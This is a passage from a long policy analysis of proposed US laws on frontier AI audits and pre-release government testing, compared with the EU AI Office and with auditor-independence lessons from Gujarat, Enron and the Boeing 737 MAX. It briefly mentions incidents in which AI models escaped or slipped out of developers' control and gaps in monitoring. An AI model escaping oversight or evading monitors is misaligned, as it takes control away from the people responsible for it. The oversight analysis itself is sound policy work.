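The IVO describes the gap as a deficiency, recommends a correction, and sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary an account of the findings and publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which include the monitoring system. If the Under Secretary or a participating attorney general thinks the company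 has redacted too much, the Under Secretary must review the redaction.

The bill therefore does much more about the gap than about the false sentence. It does not require the IVO to compare its findings with the transparency report, or the developer to correct the sentence. An IVO must report within a week if it concludes that the developer made a misleading statement to the government after an earlier assessment, but it has no such duty for statements to the public. The compliance auditor might catch the problem if the developer's framework promised complete monitoring, because the auditor would then have to describe the departure from it.

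The bill does ban knowingly inaccurate statements in transparency reports. The US attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately. The developer could owe up to $120 million if a court counted the sentence as a new violation on each of the 120 days, but no more than $1 million if the court counted it as a single false statement. The government would have to prove that the developer knew the sentence was inaccurate, and the developer could reply that the people who wrote it believed the monitoring was complete.

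There also appears to be a drafting mistake. An IVO may refer only violations of the independent verification section to the attorney general, and the ban on false statements is in a different section. The attorney general would receive the redacted assessment and could ask for the full one, so somebody at the Justice Department might notice that a company's statement contradicts it. Requiring the IVO to report the contradiction would be simpler.

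If the developer had made the same claim in a launch announcement, the ban would not apply, and the agencies that enforce the older laws against deception would handle the case. They would also handle most commercial claims, such as advertised benchmark scores, because neither the ban nor the bill's audits would cover them.

### Who would pay for it, and who would investigate

The FRONTIER Act provides no money for the Under Secretary's office, and the only fees it creates fund the register of large developers. The June draft would have let CAISI keep licensing fees on top of the $100 million a year. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that even that draft would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

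Supporters can reply that Congress usually funds agencies through separate spending bills, and that developers would pay for the audits, which are the most expensive part. Still, the office would have to write three sets of technical rules in 180 days, then judge each licence applicant's methods, read every incident report from developers and rule on disputed redactions. If a shortage of money slowed this work, it would also delay the IVO requirement itself.

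Incident reports are a second weak point. The bill defines a critical incident more broadly than the states do, including any loss of control over a model even if no one is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report most of the losses of control that California alleges in its suit, though the bill does not define "loss of control" and companies would argue about the trivial cases.

A report need only give the date, the reason the incident counts as critical, whether it involved internal use, and whatever else the Under Secretary's rules require. The Under Secretary must review the report but, unlike plane crash investigators, has no power to subpoena documents or question staff. If a company described an escape as brief and harmless, the office would have little means to check.

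The best answer to this objection is the power to order an extra assessment after an incident. An IVO with access to records and staff could find out most of what a government investigator would want to know. But that works only for very large developers, and for the rest, the attorney general would have to sue and seek evidence through the court.

Employees might also reveal what a report left out, but the FRONTIER Act gives them less protection than the June draft, which would have covered employees and contractors who reported violations. The new bill lets anyone report an incident confidentially but does not protect a worker whose employer finds out.

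### The burden on companies

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, generally supported the June draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". The group's policy director, Patrick Hedger, told Roll Call that the audits and data sharing could endanger entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records.

The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. Companies that have spent less than $1 billion on AI would not need an auditor, and few people would call a company that has spent that much a start-up. Auditors' fees also look modest for the companies that need an IVO. A team of 100 auditors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about 1.5% of the minimum a very large developer spends on AI development. But delays and demands on senior engineers' time might well cost more than the fees.

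The worry about secrets is harder to dismiss, because the bill would weaken the confidentiality that makes private auditors attractive to companies. The attorney general could obtain the IVO's unredacted report and supporting material on request, so a company's lawyers might tell staff to treat every conversation with the IVO as if it were with a prosecutor. The bill exempts these documents from public records requests and lets companies impose confidentiality rules on the IVO. Those provisions protect companies from competitors and reporters, but they would not reassure a company that fears the Justice Department.

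### What would happen to the state laws

Most opposition to the June draft was about preemption, the power of Congress to override state law. The subject was already sensitive. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft's ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it, and would not have covered laws of general applicability. The FRONTIER Act's ban covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. All three passed before the bill,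 so a court might have to decide whether their duties are "new".

Sponsors want one national standard to replace differing state laws. For the largest developers, the federal standard would go further than state law by requiring a licensed auditor to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, which no state does. It would also put the federal government, which has more technical expertise than any state, in charge of the main rules.

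But the FRONTIER Act would probably override California's ban on false safety claims, because that ban applies specifically to AI developers. California's ban applies wherever a developer makes such claims, and it covers careless statements as well as dishonest ones. The bill's own ban covers only statements in transparency reports that the developer knows to be inaccurate. Congress would therefore create a better auditor but weaken the best existing law against the false claims that the auditor might find. Copying California's wording into the bill would solve most of this problem.

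The preemption would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal safety framework and hire a compliance auditor. In the meantime, California and New York might be unable to enforce their own framework requirements. Companies have challenged other disclosure laws as compelled speech. If a court struck down the federal reporting rules, the preemption might remain in force, because nothing in the bill would automatically restore the states' powers.

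States could still apply general consumer protection law, so California's and Florida's suits against OpenAI could probably continue. They could also protect minors, regulate the businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue under the FRONTIER Act. However, a federal suit over the same violations would block or pause theirs, so an administration friendly to a company could hold up a tough state case by filing a milder one.

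### Supporters, opponents and prospects

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the FRONTIER Act and the competitive market of verifiers it would create. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, is more doubtful. Its president, Brad Carson, called the preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling. The group's statement on the new bill is titled *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

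Other groups commented in June, before the sponsors narrowed the preemption, so some may have changed their minds. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI favoured IVOs but wanted states to keep leading on AI protections. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, opposed the draft, and the leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions gave it a "hard no", the Washington Examiner reported. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". Most of these critics objected to the powers Congress would take from the states and said much less against licensed auditors.

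The companies that would have to hire IVOs may not share NetChoice's complaints. The six signatories of the White House accord left open whether its steps should become law, but that is far short of endorsing licences, fines and emergency orders. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, which would suit them better than the FRONTIER Act if it persuaded Congress that a law was unnecessary.

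The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act had apparently not advanced by early December. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

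The bill's sponsors could introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, which could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). The licensed auditor requirement may win support there more easily than the preemption clause, since unions and consumer groups usually have more influence with Democrats. But the bill offers the industry preemption in return for accepting audits, and without preemption the sponsors might lose the Republican votes they would need to overcome a Senate filibuster.

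## Compulsory government testing before release

The FRONTIER Act would leave the testing of frontier models to private firms that the developers pay. Some people would rather have a public body test the strongest models itself before release. Companies can refuse CAISI's tests today, but they couldn't refuse these. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed versions of this, though they disagree about whether the government should be able to block the release of a model that fails.

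### Why a public body

One argument for government testing is that Congress can order an agency to test every model and question its director if it doesn't, whereas a private evaluator can turn work down or run out of money. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In their letter (ARI, 2026), they asked Congress to let the government set binding standards and to make independent audits compulsory. They didn't ask for officials to run the tests, so licensed private auditors might satisfy them.

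The argument for having officials do the testing rests more on the government's classified knowledge of weapons and hacking. Private testers can use that knowledge only if the government gives them security clearances and a secure place to work.

An agency that Congress funds also doesn't lose a client when it reaches a harsh conclusion. Some agencies collect fees from the companies they review, as the FDA does from drug makers, but a drug maker can't take its application to a more lenient U.S. regulator.

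Supporters also want the tests in place before a disaster. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, drew on his experience overseeing the spy agencies to argue that the worst failures often come when governments "recognize a threat but fail to act until after a crisis". Axios previewed his speech in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii wants rules before something "horrifying" happens.

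A law could give the tester power to examine a model, publish its findings, or stop the release. Most proposals include only one or two of these powers, and headlines about "mandatory testing" seldom make clear which ones.

### Warner's July bill

Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act on 21 July 2026. His *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes it as creating "a mandatory secure testing environment" for the most advanced models. Most of the bill's text concerns the government's power to examine those models.

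The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it would cover a small company with a dangerous model, avoiding a weakness of the FRONTIER Act. The words "could be modified" matter because a little retraining may remove a model's safeguards against helping with a weapon.

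A developer can't use a count of computing operations to determine whether the bill covers its model. A new AI Risk Board inside NIST would decide which abilities bring a model under the bill. Five government bodies, including the NSA and the Treasury, would each choose at least one member, and the Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, some of them from AI companies. Members would need Top Secret clearances and would have to stay out of decisions that directly benefited them or their employers. The bill gives the board 120 days to hold its first meeting but sets no separate start date for developers' duties, so those duties could begin before the board had decided which models they applied to.

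At least 21 days before releasing a covered model, the developer would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to it, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the software needed to run it. This is much more access than outside testers usually get. With the weights, NSA staff could retrain the model to remove its refusals and ask it classified questions on their own computers, without the developer seeing the questions. Companies that run critical infrastructure could also use the NSA's test facility to see what the model could do to their systems.

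The NSA would then share "voluntary security guidance". King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the result a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The developer would not need approval to launch and would not have to fix what the testers found. The firm also points out that the bill has no provision for unfinished tests or for disagreements about results.

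Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 30 June 2027 and gives it to the testers on 9 June. On 25 June, the testers discover that the model can plan an attack on a power grid, and they send their guidance. The developer could still launch on 30 June with a system card that called the risk low, and the bill would not require the NSA to read the card or publicly contradict it.

A developer that skipped the handover could owe at least $100,000 for each day its model was on sale, or $36.5 million over a year. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, though the bill sets no maximum. The attorney general would first have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. The bill could therefore get a model off the market for a missed step, but not for being dangerous.

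The duty also applies only to models that are about to go on sale, so it would not have covered the experimental models behind the attack on Hugging Face. For such incidents, the bill offers a voluntary reporting system with no deadlines, which Warner's office compares to the one in aviation. NIST would publish anonymised accounts in a database, after consulting the developer about any safety incident. The state laws are already stricter, with deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days.

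Two smaller provisions could do more to make public claims accurate. The board would develop standard formats for the technical documents that developers publish with their models, so that companies' figures are easier to compare. NIST would also keep a registry of the covered models available to the public, in which developers could attest that they had submitted a model to the NSA's test facility.

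### The bill that Cruz stopped

Coverage in the autumn was mostly about a different Warner bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which he and Schatz introduced on 24 September. *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026) described it as requiring AI companies to test new models for safety and security before releasing them. It has the same broad aim as the July bill.

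On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the new bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Warner's office said that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner had expected this, telling reporters the week before, "Probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing."

Cruz's objection fits his record. He has long argued that heavy regulation would slow American companies down and help China. In 2025 he proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules, nearly the opposite of compulsory testing. The bill was also only five days old, and even a senator who liked it might have hesitated to pass it without a recorded vote.

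The objection did not defeat the bill on its merits, and it had no effect on the July bill. The July bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, according to Policy Soup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design*. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, lists no co-sponsors.

A group of senators had meanwhile been negotiating a tougher bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that their draft would create a legal duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the day of Cruz's objection, and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election.

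Like the FRONTIER Act, all these bills will lapse on 3 January unless they pass first. Cruz will lose his chairmanship because Democrats won control of the next Senate in November's midterm elections, as Smith noted in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. The obvious successor is Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat. In October she set out six principles for laws and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The committee should at least be more receptive to the next version of Warner's bills.

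### Proposals from two senators and two companies

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and run some of the world's fastest computers, run the testing. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights.

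A developer that released a model without taking part could owe at least $1 million a day, ten times Warner's minimum. The bill bans releases by developers that refuse the test, but it does not require a good result before release. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in mid-September that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The 2025 act does not appear to have left committee.

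OpenAI's own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. But CAISI could not block their release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan (2026), in *DEMOCRATIC GOVERNANCE OF FRONTIER AI*, a line-by-line commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. She also warns that Congress could override state laws in a day, while CAISI would need years to develop ways of measuring some of the risks, such as loss of control.

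OpenAI used to support stricter regulation than it does now. In 2023 it openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS. Anthropic's position is now the stricter of the two. Khan writes that eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

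Congress could also let the government shut down models without testing them. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. That power might limit the damage from a dangerous model, but officials could use it without learning whether the developer had described the model accurately.

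### What Europe's AI Office can do

The European Union already has compulsory powers over the same American companies because they sell their models there. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the American bills and state laws. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of these models.

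The office usually starts with documents. The Commission can demand a developer's records and answers to its questions. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require access to the model through an API or other means, including source code. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

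The Commission can also tell a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But developers don't need its approval before launch. Europe therefore has a stronger power to stop a model than Warner's July bill would create, but it has no routine government test before release.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe enough, or if they have looked for a suitable evaluator and not found one. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are so few evaluators. Signatories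 send their full safety reports to the AI Office, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce a risk.

Europe does not yet have much experience with this. The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, the AI Office worked with the companies informally and invited bids for about €9 million of contracts to support its evaluations. The European law carries penalties and its regulator still sought outside specialists, so a regulator under an American law probably would too.

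### Seeing, publishing and stopping

| Scheme | See the model | Publish findings | Stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's July bill | Yes, at least 21 days before release | No duty to publish test results | No, but skipping the handover can bring daily fines |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, including code and training data | No duty to publish each result | Only if the developer refuses to take part |
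| OpenAI's plan | Yes, CAISI would test before release | Developers would publish their own reports | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on demand | No duty to publish test results | Yes, by restricting or recalling a model |

The power to publish test results gets the least attention, though it matters most for public claims. If officials tested every frontier model and blocked the worst ones without publishing the results, customers would still not know whether the system cards for the rest were accurate. They would learn something from a blocked launch, but presumably only about a few models.

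Publishing test results could also work without a power to block release. A law could require the developer to submit its draft system card with the model, and the tester to state on launch day which claims its results supported, which they contradicted, and which it had not tested. Customers and insurers could then decide for themselves, and the FTC would have evidence for a deception case. The NIST registry in Warner's July bill would be a natural place for these statements. None of the four schemes in the table includes this arrangement.

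### Staff and deadlines

Critics doubt that the government could do the testing. CAISI is small and still has no permanent director. The NSA has far more money and excellent hackers, but it doesn't specialize in biology. Khan adds that the government's classified knowledge would be hard to use because the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements between agencies aren't yet workable.

The number of models is at least manageable. If five developers each released six covered models a year and each test took 21 days, testers would average fewer than two models at a time. Khan thinks that with only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire people who test models well if it pays for them.

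Aviation is a less reassuring precedent than Anthropic's proposal implies. The FAA has had compulsory powers for decades, but it delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that the FAA had not properly understood the flight-control software involved. A regulator with too few experts may rely on the company it regulates, even if it has strong legal powers.

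The other practical worry is delay. Three weeks is a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months, and the July bill doesn't make clear whether an updated version counts as a new model. If it does, a developer might have to wait 21 days to release an improvement to its safeguards. Supporters can reply that the government could run its tests alongside the company's own, so the launch need not be delayed by the full three weeks. The more serious problem may be that three weeks is too short for the testing, since METR spent eleven weeks on a single question about Anthropic.

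If the agency were slow, the public would suffer under OpenAI's plan, because untested models would go on sale once the deadline passed. If developers had to wait for a result however long it took, they would suffer instead, and Congress could unintentionally halt the industry by cutting the agency's budget. A reasonable compromise would let the agency extend the deadline once, for a limited time, if it published its reasons.

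### Political misuse and secrecy

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies need independent standards and auditing, not a regulator under White House control. With that control, a president could delay a model because its developer had criticised him, or speed up approval for a company that had supported him. Officials would choose the members of Warner's risk board, and the president can dismiss most of those officials at will.

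This is a good argument against giving the executive a broad power to stop releases. It is a weaker argument against a power to test models, since an official who can only test a model has less to threaten a company with. The president can also interfere without a testing law, as the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed in June. A statute that required written findings and allowed a quick appeal to a court, as the FRONTIER Act does for its emergency orders, might leave the White House less room for favouritism than it has now. A statute could also protect publication by requiring reports. The administration apparently ended CAISI's reports on leading models with only an instruction, but it could not lawfully cancel a report that Congress had required.

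An intelligence agency that tests models might also conceal what it finds. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it might be tempted to keep quiet about an ability that it found useful. The models could also be stolen from the agency. In 2017 hackers published some of its own tools, and the WannaCry attack used one of them to disrupt hospitals and businesses around the world. The weights of every leading American model would be an even more attractive target.

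Supporters could answer that testers don't always need their own copy of the model. They could work on the developer's premises, or use a version with its safeguards off through a secure connection, as the EU's rules would allow. The agency would lose some independence, because the developer would control the machines and might see the agency's questions. That seems acceptable for most tests, but the government would probably insist on using its own computers for questions about nuclear weapons.

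### The race with China

Opponents worry that American developers would wait for officials while Chinese ones pressed ahead. Warner thinks the country can improve safety without losing the race, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). A three-week wait before public release would be decisive only if America's lead were a matter of weeks. The July bill would still let a developer use the model internally during that time, including to build the next one. China has also required many public AI services since 2023 to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, largely to control political content.

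The objection is stronger for models that anyone can download. Warner's bill would apply to a Chinese company that released a covered model in the United States, but American officials would struggle to make it hand over the weights 21 days early or to collect a fine. They could test the model once it was public, as CAISI already does, but in practice the pre-release testing rule would mainly bind companies with business or assets in the United States.

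## Whether an auditor paid by the company stays independent

Under the White House accord, Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires and pays the auditor, so the auditor has a client to lose, unlike a government tester. Critics expect such an auditor to be lenient with the company. Supporters reply that accountants have worked this way for generations. There have been too few AI audits to settle the matter, but older industries have tried similar arrangements, and economists have tested one of them in a randomised experiment.

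### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to get an outside audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and to the state's Pollution Control Board. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

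Hardly anyone trusted the audit reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they tested an alternative with the board. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

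1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

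Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, without the auditors expecting it. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the re-checks found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough for a plant to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

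The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where they had been assigned, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result. Some false reporting continued, though, as auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research centre, J-PAL, puts the fall at 28%. Almost all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants accounted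 for most of the improvement, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all four. Paying auditors for accuracy may have had an effect of its own, since reported pollution jumped at the new-system plants just when that pay began, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomise the timing. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Even with re-checks, a reputation for leniency remains valuable if plants can still choose their auditors, and an auditor whose work nobody re-checks can keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers.

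Gujarat adopted much of the package across the state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits which plant. The plants pay the auditors again, but at a fixed rate, and academic auditors re-check the work, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the study. India's 2025 national audit rules also use random assignment, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

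The size of the effect probably won't carry over to AI, because a frontier developer can easily afford a proper audit and METR's reviews of Anthropic look nothing like the invented readings in Gujarat. The failure of Gujarat's old rules is a more useful lesson, because they included certification, limits on repeat work and the threat of losing a licence, the kinds of safeguard that people usually propose for AI auditors. These safeguards did little good while plants chose their auditors and nobody checked the readings.

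### Enron and the auditors' auditor

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits by more than half a billion dollars. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen was one of the five biggest accounting firms in the world and had a valuable reputation to lose.

Andersen also had a lot of income to lose. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting. When Andersen's partners met in early 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, they noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. Carl Bass, one of the firm's accounting experts, had objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off Enron's work after Enron complained. Enron's chief accounting officer had also come from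 Andersen.

Andersen staff shredded documents as an investigation approached, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Listed companies still pay their own auditors, but the act requires a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose figures are under review, to hire, pay and oversee them. It bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and makes the lead partner on an audit step down after five years. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive or a senior finance officer, that person's old firm generally can't audit the company for a year. Three former chairmen of the SEC wanted Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly as well,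 but it declined.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and punishes bad work. It is the model for the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through an annual fee, which they can't withhold if they dislike the results. The board inspects the biggest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and must publish a report on each inspection.

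The inspectors look mainly for audits in which the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence. The PCAOB (2026) notes that such a finding does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong. Among the "Big Four", whose clients make up about 80% of the value of listed companies, the share of inspected audits with this fault rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. It then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Flook (2026) reports in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* that the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. More than twenty years after Enron, and despite every legal safeguard, inspectors were still finding that auditors had signed off on many accounts without enough evidence, which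 few outsiders would have known without the inspections.

The latest figures may reflect the board as much as the auditors. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the board, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC, which appoints the board's members, then replaced all but one of them. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from EY, one of the Big Four. EY's fault rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year.

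George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, finds improvement on this scale implausible. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings after the firms objected. He admits that he is speculating, because the law keeps such objections secret. The rate was 12% in 2020, so 8% seems a little less strange than he suggests. But he reasonably asks whether the former EY auditors at the two regulators stayed out of decisions on their old firm.

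The board is also punishing fewer auditors and has less money. It brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). It cut its 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board has since approved a further cut, which needs the SEC's consent, and plans to overhaul its inspections to find faulty audits faster. The board has also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

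### Boeing employees acting for the government

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing selected and paid these employees and could dismiss them. An FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw about 1,500 of them.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated the plane was climbing too steeply. Faulty sensor readings triggered it repeatedly before both crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

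Official inquiries found failures at both Boeing and the FAA. An international panel of aviation regulators reported that the FAA had a poor grasp of MCAS, and that there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the agency. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development and that key FAA engineers did not know. A House committee's 2020 report described Boeing employees who knew of safety problems and did not tell the FAA. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents authorised to act for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

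In late 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each of these employees individually and banned manufacturers from interfering with their work. Congress still let the FAA delegate the work to them, because the FAA would have needed far more engineers to do it itself.

An outside AI auditor would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, because it would have other clients and a separate employer. Boeing's employees more closely resemble the internal review teams that the accord's signatories have promised to form.

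### Five safeguards

Independence depends on several arrangements that a law can set separately.

One factor is who selects the auditor. In Gujarat, plants could choose their own auditors, which made it profitable for auditors to be lenient. Sarbanes-Oxley gives the choice to independent directors, which helps against dishonest managers, but directors may also prefer good news about their company.

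Who pays an auditor matters mainly because the payer can usually stop paying. Payment by the company threatens independence less if the fee is fixed and somebody else assigns the auditor, as in Gujarat since 2015. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers and a levy on the industry. They think insurers look promising because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. But they find little evidence about how such schemes work in practice and don't recommend any of them. They recommend only that the field make progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

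Someone also has to re-check a sample of the auditor's work, using the original evidence or repeating the tests. The report alone is not enough, because a well-written report can rest on measurements that nobody took.

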